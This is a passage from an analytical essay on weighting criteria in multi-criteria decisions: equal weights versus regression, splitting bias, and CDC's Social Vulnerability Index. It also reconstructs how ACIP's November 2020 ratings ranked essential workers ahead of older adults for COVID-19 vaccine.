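| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the fifth problem, judges estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses. The judges and random weights both reached 0.84, while equal weights reached 0.97.

An earlier paper had argued that formulas based on experts' judgements worked because they captured the experts' valid principles. Dawes (1972) withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* after random weights did about as well.

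Equal weights do well partly because they don't have to be estimated. Regression also fits chance patterns in its sample, so its weights do worse on new cases. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per measurement. The study of Illinois grades had only 9 (90 students and 10 measurements), and equal weights beat regression. The psychiatric study had about 78 cases per measurement, and regression clearly did better.

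Predictions also change little when the weights change. If two measurements are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first double still correlates 0.80 with one that counts the second double. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to put a limit on the loss from replacing every weight with 0.5. For k uncorrelated measurements whose true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer calculates an expected loss of less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared error of each weight is 0.25²/3, or 1/48. The expected loss for two measurements is therefore about 4%, rather than 2%. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that Laughlin had found errors in the estimate, but they still accept Wainer's conclusion for prediction.

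Einhorn and Hogarth worked out the worst case in 1975. If every pair among k measurements has the same correlation r, the squared correlation between the equal-weight sum and the sum with the true weights is at least

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four measurements and r = 0.5, this is 0.625, which means a correlation of at least 0.79. Even someone who cared about only one of the four would get a fairly similar ranking from equal weights. The minimum correlation falls as r falls, reaching 0.50 at r = 0.

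All these results depend on measurements being on comparable scales. Dawes calls adding test scores and grade averages without standardising them "nonsensical". The researchers could also check their scales and weights against an outcome. Dawes, for instance, turned verbal labels for a college's selectivity into the numbers 1 to 6. This is doubtful in principle, but he could then test how well the resulting sum predicted the faculty's ratings. A committee deciding how much fairness matters relative to deaths has no later measurement that could show its weights were right.

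### Why choosing is different

Wainer limits the advice to people who are "interested solely in prediction" and whose measurements correlate positively. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that the measurements hardly ever correlate positively when a committee is choosing between options.

Among all applicants, those with good grades tend to have good test scores. But an admissions committee needs weights only to choose between applicants when neither dominates the other. If there are two criteria and no ties, then once the committee removes every dominated applicant, the ranking of the rest on one criterion is the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, as with X and Y. With more criteria, the rankings need not be exact reverses, but the correlations between criteria still tend to be negative.

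Stillwell and Edwards illustrate this with eight imaginary cars and random scores on four criteria. Across all eight cars, every correlation between criteria is positive. Four of the cars are dominated, and among the other four, the correlation between the second and third criteria is −0.89. A buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 prefers car 3 to car 2 by 78.70 to 65.10. Equal weights put car 2 first by 77.25 to 66.25, although it is worth 17.3% less than car 3 by the buyer's own weights. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.90 even though they rank different cars first.

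McClelland calculates that when two criteria are uncorrelated and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal-weight totals correlate 0.89 with the true totals. But when the correlation between the criteria is −0.93, which McClelland considers typical of a moderate trade-off, equal-weight totals explain only 12.4% of the variance in the true totals, and choosing the top option by equal weights loses 10% of the available value. For eight criteria with an average correlation of −0.11, Einhorn and Hogarth's formula gives a minimum squared correlation between equal-weight and true totals of only about 0.03.

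The loss from equal weights depends on the options. McClelland finds that if one option is nearly the best on both criteria, equal weights lose less than 10% whatever the true weights are. If every gain on one criterion comes with a roughly equal loss on the other, equal weights can lose almost half. McClelland also finds that weights in the right order of importance usually lose little, even when their exact values are wrong. In an unpublished simulation that Stillwell and Edwards report, Seaver compared several sets of weights on 100 undominated options with five criteria. Totals from equal weights correlated 0.51 with totals from the true weights, while totals from weights that were much flatter than the true ones but in the correct order correlated 0.96.

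### Are equal weights neutral?

The remaining argument for equal weights is that they favor no side when people disagree. One test of this came in 1974, when the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets, and suggested equal weights because the policymakers could not agree on any. According to Dawes, the chosen bullet stopped attackers better and injured people less than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it.

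Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights, but the new bullet dominated the old one, so any positive weights would have ranked it higher. The weights did matter for choosing among the best bullets, and McClelland shows that only three of the 80 could come first under any weights. With each criterion scaled from 0 for the worst of the three to 1 for the best, their scores for stopping power and for avoiding injury were (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The first wins if stopping power has a weight below 0.33, the second between 0.33 and 0.54, and the third above 0.54.

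Equal weights select the middle bullet, but this is less of a compromise than it looks, because a member who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7 would value that bullet at only 0.45 and the third at 0.70. The result also depends on the scales. Equal weights would select the most powerful bullet if the committee made the range for injury a quarter wider than the spread among these bullets, and the mildest if it instead made the range for stopping power two and a half times as wide as the spread. Each side could therefore argue for its preferred bullet and still call the weights equal. Giving each criterion equal weight also differs from giving each domain equal weight. Denver's original list had two criteria for harm and one for stopping power, so equal weight for each criterion would give harm two-thirds of the total.

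Equal weights can reverse a ranking that all the members agree on. In the influenza example, older adults rank first whenever deaths averted has a weight above 0.54. Suppose three members want to give deaths averted weights of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. All three would vaccinate older adults first, but if they settle their disagreement over the weight by adopting equal weights, schoolchildren rank first.

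A more modest defence is that equal weights are easy to explain and stop a member from adjusting the weights to favour a particular group. Preventing such adjustments helps only if the committee also fixes the ranges before it sees each group's figures, because otherwise a member can adjust the ranges instead.

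## What happens when one concern is counted under several criteria?

If a committee gives *n* criteria equal weight and *m* of them express the same concern, that concern gets *m/n* of the total weight. This is why harm has two-thirds of the weight in the Denver example. Analysts call dividing one concern into several criteria *splitting*.

Suppose group P scores 3 on health and 1 on equity, while group Q scores 1 on health and 2 on equity. The committee then splits equity into three criteria for access by poor households, minority groups and rural areas, and P and Q each keep their original equity score on all three.

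| Equity criteria | Weight on equity | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

P leads by 2 points on health and Q by 1 point on equity, so P ranks first as long as equity weighs less than twice as much as health. If all criteria have equal weight, counting equity under two criteria produces a tie, and counting it under three puts Q ahead.

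The effect is large on longer lists too. If a committee weights five criteria equally and then splits one into three, that concern's weight rises from 1/5 (20%) to 3/7 (43%), and each of the other four falls to 1/7 (14%). A member who wants equity to count for more can ask for a higher weight, which others are likely to dispute, or propose another equity criterion, which they may see as an effort to be thorough.

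### One fact or two concerns?

The extra weight is a mistake if two criteria measure the same thing. If the district in the influenza example added "hospital deaths averted" to its list, it would count every averted hospital death twice. The overlap is harder to spot when one criterion affects another. An estimate of the deaths averted by the whole campaign, for example, would already reflect the share of people the nurses can reach, so a separate feasibility criterion would count that share again. The district avoided this by measuring deaths averted per 10,000 doses, which does not depend on that share.

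Other criteria rise and fall together but express different concerns. A poor district may have both more chronic illness and fewer clinics. A committee can care about illness and access for separate reasons, and may think that a district with both problems has a stronger claim than a district with only one. To check whether two criteria express different concerns, a member can imagine two groups that tie on the first and differ on the second. If the groups tie on deaths averted, few people would care how many of those deaths would have happened in hospital, but many would still care which group had fewer clinics.

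Marttunen, Haag and colleagues suggest using correlation analysis to help find overlapping criteria. A high correlation between two criteria is a good reason to look more closely, but it can't establish that they count the same concern, because it depends on which options are being scored and doesn't show why members care about each criterion.

Correlation also affects how strongly a set of criteria pulls on the ranking. Suppose m criteria have equal weight and equal spread, and every pair has the same correlation r. The spread of their subtotal is then

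√(m + m(m − 1)r)

times the spread of one criterion. For three identical criteria this is 3. It falls to about 2.4 when r is 0.5 and to 1.7 when the criteria are uncorrelated, because a group's high score on one then often meets a low score on another. Three copies of one fact therefore move the ranking more than three unrelated concerns, although the total weight is the same.

### When is it valid to add the scores?

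Even without double counting, a committee can add scores only if its preferences meet a condition that decision theorists call *preferential independence*. When two options differ on some criteria and tie on the rest, the committee's preference between them must not depend on the level at which they tie. *Mutual* preferential independence means that this holds for every choice of the tied criteria. If preferences are mutually independent in this sense, at least three criteria matter, and some technical conditions hold, a sum of scores can represent the committee's preferences. With only two criteria, a further condition is needed.

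Suppose a committee compares vaccination plans on coverage in the north, coverage in the south, and cost. Plan 1 reaches 80% of the north for $5 million, and plan 2 reaches 60% for $3 million. If both plans reach 80% of the south, the committee may prefer plan 1, because plan 2 would leave coverage lower in the north than in the south. If both reach only 60% of the south, it may prefer plan 2, because the extra $2 million would create a gap between the regions. These preferences are reasonable, but no weighted sum can produce both, because a criterion on which the plans tie can't change their order. The committee might fix this by replacing its two coverage criteria with average coverage and the gap between the regions.

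Pöyhönen (1998) writes in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that criteria often don't meet this condition and that analysts mostly don't check it. They add the scores anyway, because a sum is simple and its weights are easy to interpret.

A committee can have correlated criteria without violating preferential independence, or the reverse, because correlation depends on how the options score and preferential independence depends on what people want. Oppla's *Identifying and structuring objectives/criteria*, a guide for environmental planners, lists non-redundancy and independence as separate properties of a good criterion. The two problems also need different fixes. Three identical equity criteria do no harm if each gets a third of the weight that equity deserves, but no choice of weights would fix the original criteria for the two regions.

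### Two remedies

A committee can weight its domains first and then divide each domain's weight among the criteria inside it. If health and equity each get half the weight, P beats Q by 2 to 1.5, no matter how many equity criteria there are.

The m/n rule then applies to the domains. A committee that lists justice and health inequities as separate domains, as ACIP did among its three ethical principles for COVID-19 vaccine, gives fairness two shares instead of the one it would get under a single "equity" domain. Equal domain weights also produce unequal criterion weights when the domains contain different numbers of criteria. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, imagine one domain with two criteria and another with five. If all seven criteria matter equally, each should weigh 1/7, so the larger domain needs 2.5 times the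 weight of the smaller. Equal domain weights would instead give 0.25 to each criterion in the smaller domain and 0.10 to each in the larger one.

The other remedy is to merge overlapping criteria. If the committee merges its three equity criteria, equity's weight drops from 3/4 to 1/2. That weight is right if the three criteria measured the same thing. If poor households, minority groups and rural areas were separate concerns, merging them cuts the weight of each from 1/4 to 1/6. The committee also needs a rule for combining the three scores. An average lets good access in rural areas make up for bad access among minority groups, while using the worst of the three scores does not.

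Both remedies put P back in first place in the example, but only because they assume that equity as a whole should count as much as health. A committee that thought equity mattered three times as much as health would get the right answer from the list with three equity criteria.

### Do people correct for splitting?

A committee that sets its own weights could cancel the effect of splitting a concern by giving each part less weight, but experiments show that people often don't. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the criteria for three objectives, using three to six criteria in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that the researchers had spelled out in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat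 smaller when the researchers worked out the weights from people's judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that detail makes a concern more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

In Pöyhönen's thesis, people gave one of two objectives about half the weight, on average, when neither was divided into criteria. When the researchers split that objective into four criteria and the other into two, its total weight rose to 0.64. Equal weights for all six criteria would have given it 4/6, or 0.67, so the average person did little to correct for the split.

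But individuals differed widely. One person in the same data gave the objective almost the same weight as a whole (0.77) and in four parts (0.79 in total). Other people gave a concern less weight after it was split. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticise earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards even weights because people's different priorities cancel out. This is a fair objection to any claim that everyone has the bias, but averaging can't explain the whole shift. If each person had given the objective the same total both times, the average total would not have changed.

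Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, trace the shifts in weight when a criterion is split to two causes. People's numbers mostly reflect which criteria matter more, not how much more, and the analyst then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose a member gives 100 points to the most important criterion and 10 fewer to each one after it. With health at 100 and equity at 90, equity gets 47% of the weight. If equity is split into two criteria, the member gives health 100 and the equity criteria 90 and 80, so equity gets 63%. To keep equity at 47%, the member would have had to give each of its two criteria 45 points.

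The same habit can also lower a concern's weight. Suppose a member gives 10 points to the least important criterion and adds 10 for each step up in importance. If equity ranks first of three criteria, it gets 30 of the 60 points, or half the weight. If equity is then split into two criteria, the member may judge each part less important than either of the other criteria. The two parts then get 10 and 20 points, the others get 30 and 40, and equity's total weight falls to 30%.

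Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a related mechanism in which people start from equal weights and adjust towards their real priorities, but stop too soon. Suppose a member thinks equity deserves 0.30 and moves only halfway from equal weights. Equity then gets 0.32 if it is one of three criteria, but 0.45 if it is split into three of five. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic criteria twice, once all together and once domain by domain, and the results fitted the model. They also used the model to estimate each person's weights without the bias.

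Usually nobody can say which of a person's two sets of weights is the true one. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe an earlier experiment by Rezaei that avoided this problem by using a task with known weights. With two common methods, people set the small weights too high and the large ones too low, as they would if they had started from equal weights and adjusted them too little.

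### Does a warning help?

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested the effect of instruction and training on this bias in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. University students and local residents weighted the same concerns in differently arranged lists. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The total weight the residents gave a concern grew in proportion to its number of parts, much as the m/n rule predicts.

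The students' success may not extend to members of the public on a health panel, who are probably more like the residents. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some of the students treated the experiment as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias, which shows that they understood the arithmetic. Marttunen and colleagues also found five experiments that focused on splitting. The researchers in all five reported that splitting changed the weights, and the bias appeared even among people who had been told to avoid it.

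Similar effects appear when people divide a resource instead of setting weights. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe a general tendency to spread money, choices or belief evenly over the available categories. Williams et al. (2020) report that the categories strongly influence people even when they allocate by need, and that the effect also appeared in a later experiment where participants saw both possible ways of dividing incomes into bands. A committee that lists one population group on three lines may therefore give it more doses. However, in three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues spread varieties of candy across bowls and found no clear sign that the arrangement affected people's choices, though they don't dispute the effect in general.

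### What happens when people weight domains first?

Marttunen and colleagues also looked for such effects in 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, nearly all of which used domain-by-domain weighting. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the average criterion weighed more in the domain with the fewest criteria than in the domain with the most. They call this the *asymmetry bias*. It works against a concern that has many criteria, whereas splitting a concern into more criteria usually works in its favour.

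The starting point in Jacobi and Hobbs's model can explain both. A domain with five criteria starts with five shares of the weight if someone weights all the criteria together, but only one if they weight the domains first. In the example with domains of two and five criteria, a member who thinks all seven criteria matter equally should give the domains 0.29 and 0.71. If the member starts from 0.50 each and moves only halfway to those weights, the domains get 0.39 and 0.61, so each criterion gets 0.20 in the small domain and 0.12 in the large one.

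The 71% is weaker evidence of a bias than the experiments, because the people in these cases weighted each list only once. Some of them may have thought that the domains mattered equally, in which case each criterion in a large domain should get less weight. In cases with two to four main domains, only 5% of the sets of weights came close to equal, and the lightest domain averaged 0.15 while the heaviest averaged 0.43.

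Long lists of criteria caused a different problem. In three of the cases, which had 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight lightest criteria together weighed as much as the heaviest one. An option could therefore make up for the worst result on the most important criterion by doing well on the five to eight least important. The participants may have wanted this, but a committee would need to ask them.

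### The Social Vulnerability Index

CDC's Social Vulnerability Index shows how much can depend on whether criteria or domains are weighted equally. CDC built the index to help planners find communities that would need extra support in a disaster. It gives each area a percentile rank on every variable, such as poverty or crowded housing, and adds up the ranks. The variables count equally, so domains, which CDC calls themes, have more weight if they contain more variables.

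The 2018 version, which was current when COVID-19 vaccination began, has 15 variables. The 2020 version has 16.

| Theme | Variables, 2018 | Weight, 2018 | Variables, 2020 | Weight, 2020 | Weight if themes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 4 | 27% | 5 | 31% | 25% |
| Household characteristics, including age and disability | 4 | 27% | 5 | 31% | 25% |
| Minority status (with language in 2018) | 2 | 13% | 1 | 6% | 25% |
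| Housing type and transport | 5 | 33% | 5 | 31% | 25% |

In the 2018 version, the ranking of two hypothetical areas depends on whether each variable or each theme gets equal weight. Area A is at the 90th percentile on both minority status and language and at the 50th on everything else. Area B is at the 70th percentile on all five housing and transport variables and at the 50th on the rest. With percentile ranks expressed from 0 to 1, adding up the variables gives B 8.5 and A 8.3, so B ranks as more vulnerable. If each theme gets equal weight instead, A averages 0.60 and B 0.55, so A ranks as more vulnerable.

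If the index gave each theme equal weight, an area's score would depend on how the variables were grouped into themes. In the 2020 version, CDC moved the variable for limited English from the minority theme to the household theme. Because the index weights every variable equally, the move alone did not change any area's total. If the themes had been weighted equally instead, the move would have cut the weight of limited English from 1/8 to 1/20 and raised the weight of minority status from 1/8 to 1/4.

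Giving every variable equal weight is no more neutral a way to allocate a vaccine. The share of residents under 18 adds as much to an area's total as the share aged 65 or over, although COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. That is hard to defend as a measure of who most needs a COVID-19 vaccine, though it may suit a plan for evacuating a flooded town, where children need help too.

The weight on race was particularly important. Pathak, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* that a draft plan from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, proposed using the index within each priority tier instead of using race directly. They point out that the index still includes race and ethnicity. Minority status is one of its 15 variables and has a weight of about 7%. Minority status may affect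 the ranking more than this weight suggests, because areas with many minority residents often rank high on poverty and other variables as well.

The National Academies' plan advised states to direct 10% of their vaccine to high-risk areas identified by the index. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, report that two-thirds of states considered some form of geographic targeting. ACIP left the provision out of its recommendations, and Parker and colleagues think the omission is partly why states did little to carry out such plans.

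HIP's *A prioritization algorithm for healthcare personnel* describes a way to use the index and a worker's age to rank health workers with similar exposure at work when there is too little vaccine for all of them. The index already includes the share of older residents, so combining the whole index with age counts age twice, once for the worker and once for the neighbourhood.

Setting aside a fixed share of doses, as in the 10% proposal, limits the damage from splitting one concern into several criteria. The size of the reserve determines how much vaccine goes to disadvantaged areas, so adding a variable to the index can change only which areas qualify. Pathak and colleagues simulated such a reserve using the Area Deprivation Index and CDC's 2018 guidelines for an influenza pandemic. Black and Indigenous people made up 24.6% of COVID-19 deaths by August 2020, but without a reserve they would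 have received about 17.5% of the first 100 million doses. When 40% of doses were reserved for people with high deprivation scores, Black and Indigenous people's share of doses came close to their share of deaths at a supply of about 75 million doses.

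## How did essential workers come to rank ahead of older adults in the US vaccine plan of November 2020?

By the autumn of 2020, published plans for COVID-19 vaccine agreed that health workers should get the first doses, but ACIP still had to decide who came next. At its 23 November meeting, the committee judged the vaccines in words and also saw three population groups rated with plus signs.

The ratings came from ACIP's COVID-19 Vaccines Work Group, a panel of committee members, outside experts and federal staff that prepares options for the full committee. Its plan had three phases. Phase 1a covered about 21 million healthcare personnel and 3 million residents of nursing homes and other long-term care facilities. Phase 1b covered about 87 million essential workers outside health care, in jobs such as teaching, policing, farming and transport. Phase 1c covered more than 100 million adults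 with high-risk medical conditions, such as obesity and diabetes, and 53 million adults aged 65 and over. Many people belong to more than one group.

### The ratings

In *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Dooling (2020) presented the ratings below for the work group. Bold rows are the domain ratings, and the rows under them are the criteria.

| Domain or criterion | Essential workers | High-risk conditions | Aged 65 and over |
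|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| **Implementation** | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Values of the group | + | ++ | +++ |
| Feasibility | ++ | + | ++ |
| **Ethics** | +++ | + | + |
| Maximise benefits and minimise harms | +++ | ++ | +++ |
| Promote justice | +++ | ++ | ++ |
| Mitigate health inequities | +++ | + | + |

The slides give a reason for most of these ratings but don't define the signs or state how much two groups must differ to get different ratings.

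### Why science was a tie

Each group had some claim to a high rating on science. Young adults caught the virus most often, with 3,965 reported cases per 100,000 people aged 18 to 24, compared with 2,009 at ages 65 to 79. Older people were far more likely to die of it, with 15 deaths per 100,000 people at ages 35 to 54, 149 at ages 65 to 79 and 649 at age 80 and over. People with one high-risk condition were 2.5 times as likely to be hospitalized as people with none, and people with three or more were five times as likely.

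The evidence for essential workers was the least direct, because it described young adults in general. Dooling, Marin and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* that no national system tracked COVID-19 among these workers.

The work group's main reason for treating the groups as equal was a computer model. Biggerstaff (2020) had presented a first version to ACIP on 30 October in *Modeling Strategies for the Initial Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines*. In every scenario, healthcare personnel received the first 20 million two-dose courses. The next 20 million courses went to only one of the three groups, and the following 160 million went to everyone in those groups who was still unvaccinated. The model assumed that everybody accepted the vaccine and that clinics could vaccinate 10 million people a week.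 It calculated infections and deaths over six months.

Vaccinating older adults first prevented more deaths, while vaccinating either of the other groups first prevented more infections. The size of the difference depended on whether the vaccine prevented infection and transmission or only severe disease. The November figures are based on a vaccine that is 90% effective instead of 70%.

| Advantage | October | November |
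|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths averted by starting with people aged 65 and over, if the vaccine blocks infection | 1–4% | 0.5–2% |
| The same, if the vaccine only blocks disease | 2–11% | 2–6.5% |
| Extra infections averted by starting with workers or high-risk adults | 1–5% | 1–3% |

The work group called these differences "minimal" and concluded that ethics and implementation might greatly influence the order. It also noted that the campaign's timing relative to the next rise in cases mattered more than which group went first. The advantage for older adults was also uncertain, and it nearly disappeared in an October test of a vaccine that blocked infection but worked only half as well in older people.

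But calling the difference minimal was a value judgement. If a campaign averted 100,000 deaths, an extra 0.5 to 6.5% would mean 500 to 6,500 more lives saved. According to Physician's Weekly, Biggerstaff told the October meeting that if the goal was to avert deaths, people aged 65 and over should come before essential workers.

The modelled head start was also much smaller than the one in the November plan. Twenty million courses are 40 million doses, or four weeks' supply at the modelled pace, and would cover little more than a third of older adults. The plan put all 87 million workers ahead of older adults, which would take 174 million doses, or more than 17 weeks' supply. The actual delay for older adults would have been shorter, since some workers would refuse the vaccine and the phases would overlap. Even so, comparing four-week head starts probably understates how many additional deaths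 the proposed order would have caused.

### Why older adults led on implementation

The ratings for "values of the group" follow a survey of 3,541 adults from September 2020. In it, 41% of essential workers said they were not likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 34% of people with a high-risk condition and 30% of people aged 65 and over. The groups received +, ++ and +++ in that order. An 11-point difference in reluctance therefore led to a gap of two plus signs, while a difference of up to 6.5% in deaths averted led to no gap. The work group may have had reasons for using such different scales, but the slides don't give any.

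ACIP members had reservations about ranking a group lower because its members were reluctant to be vaccinated. One view in CDC's minutes of the meeting was that low acceptance should lead to more outreach and education, not fewer doses. On that view, the values criterion should get little or no weight, which would favor essential workers.

On feasibility, the work group expected trouble reaching essential workers who worked shifts, in rural areas or at several jobs, though employers could host clinics. Older adults might have to travel long distances to central sites, but a pharmacy programme for care homes already existed. Both groups received ++. High-risk adults received + because clinics would have to check who qualified, and small clinics might be unable to order or store the vaccine.

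### Why workers led on ethics

The ethics criteria come from *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020), which CDC published on the day of the meeting. The paper sets out four principles. The work group rated the groups on the first three, and ACIP applied the fourth, transparency, to its own procedure.

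*Maximise benefits and minimise harms* covers the running of society as well as illness and death. Workers received +++ for what ACIP calls a multiplier effect, meaning that a worker who stays healthy also protects other people or keeps a service going. Older adults received +++ because they had the highest burden of hospital admissions and deaths. High-risk adults, whose burden was high but lower, received ++.

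*Promote justice* means giving everyone an equal opportunity to be vaccinated and removing unfair barriers. Workers received +++ because many could not work from home, and because vaccinating them early might reduce barriers in occupations with low vaccine uptake. The other two groups received ++, with a note that some members would need focused outreach. Low uptake therefore counted in workers' favour under justice, although it had counted against them under values. Difficulty of access was also treated unevenly, since workers were hard to reach too but were not marked down for it under justice.

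Within ethics, the groups' scores differed most on *Mitigate health inequities*. According to the slides, essential workers received +++ because racial and ethnic minorities were over-represented in many essential industries and about a quarter of essential workers lived in low-income families. High-risk adults received + even though some conditions are more common among minorities and rural residents, because getting a diagnosis requires access to health care. For older adults, the slides list the high death rate in shared housing and the small share of minorities among people over 65.

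The slide leaves out the disproportionate rates of hospitalization and death among older people in some minority groups, which McClung and colleagues had included in their own table. Vaccinating older adults early would therefore also have protected minorities. The case for workers was also less clear than the rating suggests. An August slide in Dooling (2020), *COVID-19 vaccine prioritization*, describes the racial and ethnic make-up of healthcare personnel and essential workers as similar to that of the US population.

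Several facts support a higher rating for workers, but they don't establish that the gap should be two steps instead of one. Even a workforce that mirrors the population contains a larger share of minorities than the population over 65 does. Infections were also very unequal within the workforce. In Utah, Hispanic and non-White people made up 24% of workers in the affected sectors but 73% of the cases in workplace outbreaks. An age rule could miss deaths among younger members of minority groups. A representative of the Indian Health Service later told ACIP that American Indians and Alaska Natives in their twenties, thirties and forties were dying of COVID-19 at about 8 to 12 times the rate of White people of the same age.

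### What happens when the ratings are added up

The November slides show no totals and give no sign that anyone calculated them. The sums below are a reconstruction, counting +, ++ and +++ as 1, 2 and 3, to test whether the ratings support the proposed order.

| Rule | Essential workers | High-risk conditions | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the three domain ratings | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Add all six criteria, counting science as one | 15 | 11 | 14 |
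| Average the criteria in each domain, then add | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Add the criteria, with justice and inequities averaged into one | 12 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Add the criteria, leaving out inequities | 12 | 10 | 13 |

Workers come first under the two simplest rules, but only by one point. Their lead in the six-criterion total depends on splitting justice and inequities into separate criteria. Averaging the two into one criterion puts older adults half a point ahead. Combining them is defensible because McClung and colleagues describe both principles partly in terms of removing barriers to vaccination for disadvantaged people, but justice also covers the risks of working on site, which are distinct from racial disparities in death rates.

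Moving ++ closer to + or to +++ changes the ranking only where the two groups tied at 7.5. Workers rank first there if ++ is closer to +, and older adults rank first if it is closer to +++. Workers still lead under the first two rules, and older adults still lead when justice and inequities are averaged or inequities is left out.

High-risk adults can't rank first under any positive weights, because older adults have higher ratings on values, feasibility and benefits and equal ratings on the other criteria.

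### Which weights put workers first?

On the domain ratings, workers trail older adults by one point on implementation and lead by two on ethics. They come first when

2 × (weight of ethics) > weight of implementation

So essential workers rank ahead of older adults even if ethics has only a little more than half the weight of implementation. The weight of science doesn't affect the ranking because all three groups tie on it, as both groups did on safety in the influenza example.

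On the six criteria, workers and older adults also tie on feasibility and benefits, so only three criteria affect which group ranks higher. Workers lead by one point on justice and two on inequities, and older adults lead by two on values. Workers therefore come first when the weight of inequities plus half the weight of justice exceeds the weight of values. Deaths were considered under science and benefits, but the work group rated workers and older adults equal on both, so deaths do not affect the ranking.

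If every combination of weights is equally likely, workers rank first under two-thirds of the combinations and older adults under one-third, whether the weights apply to the three domains or the six criteria. These shares depend on the ratings the work group chose, and a small change to those ratings would matter more than most changes to the weights. If workers had received ++ on science instead of +++, they would have tied with older adults at 7 on the domain ratings and at 14 on the criteria. A ++ would have been easy to defend, because death rates were at least ten times as high among older people as among middle-aged people.

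Rating older adults + for ethics as a whole was another choice, since their ratings on the three ethics criteria (+++, ++ and +) average ++. That raised the workers' lead on ethics from one point to two. With ++, older adults would have tied with workers at 8 points.

The slides give no rule for these summaries. In every column, the implementation rating equals the higher of the two ratings beneath it, and the ethics rating equals the lowest of the three. Using the highest rating in both domains would put older adults first by 9 to 8, and using the lowest in both would put workers first by 7 to 6. The work group may have thought that inequities should count most within ethics, and McClung and colleagues called for "particular consideration" of inequities if supplies stayed short. Giving inequities the most weight is defensible, but it is a decision about weights, and the slides do not present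 it as one.

### Agreement in November and criticism in December

In a discussion on 23 November, without a formal vote, all 14 voting members said they agreed with putting essential workers in phase 1b. CDC's minutes list two reasons. The first was that many workers faced a higher risk because of their jobs. The second was that the plan could improve equity, because minorities were over-represented in essential industries and lived in badly affected communities. Twelve members supported all three phases as presented, and the other two wanted better data on residents of long-term care facilities.

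On 1 December, ACIP voted to put healthcare personnel and residents of long-term care facilities in phase 1a. CDC staff still proposed essential workers for 1b and older adults for 1c, but the committee did not discuss those phases that day, as the Pulitzer Center reported.

The plan had drawn considerable criticism by the time ACIP met to vote on it on 20 December, according to *CDC Advisors Draw Fire for COVID-19 Vaccine Recommendations*. Some of the doubts came from the officials who would have to carry it out. The Association of Immunization Managers surveyed its 64 members before the meeting, and 25 replied. Of those, 59% preferred to start with people aged 65 and over and people with underlying conditions, and 41% preferred to start with essential workers. The association's representative warned that states would have to explain why younger, healthier workers were going ahead of older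 people.

ACIP's *Summary Report* (2020), the minutes of that meeting, also records the response of José Romero, the committee's chair, to claims that its recommendations excluded racial groups. Romero said that ACIP had never targeted any racial or ethnic group, that its priorities followed the burden of disease, and that White people were the majority in the groups it had chosen. He was right that no phase excluded anyone by race. But race did influence the order, which is what some critics objected to. It was among the stated reasons for scoring the workers +++ and the older adults + on inequities, and among the reasons the members gave for agreeing with the order.

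### The December revision

The work group brought a different plan to the December meeting.

| Phase | Proposed on 23 November | Recommended on 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| 1b | All essential workers outside health care (87 million) | People aged 75 and over (21 million) and frontline essential workers (30 million) |
| 1c | People aged 65 and over and adults with high-risk conditions | People aged 65 to 74, people aged 16 to 64 with high-risk conditions, and other essential workers (57 million) |

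Frontline workers were those who had to work on site and close to other people, a distinction that the work group based partly on the National Academies' framework. The slides in Dooling's December version of *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020) keep the headings of science, implementation and ethics but replace the plus signs with a two-column chart. One column is for preventing illness and death and the other for preserving the functioning of society, and each phase has groups in both. The ethics table now mentions the disproportionate death rates among older members of minority groups.

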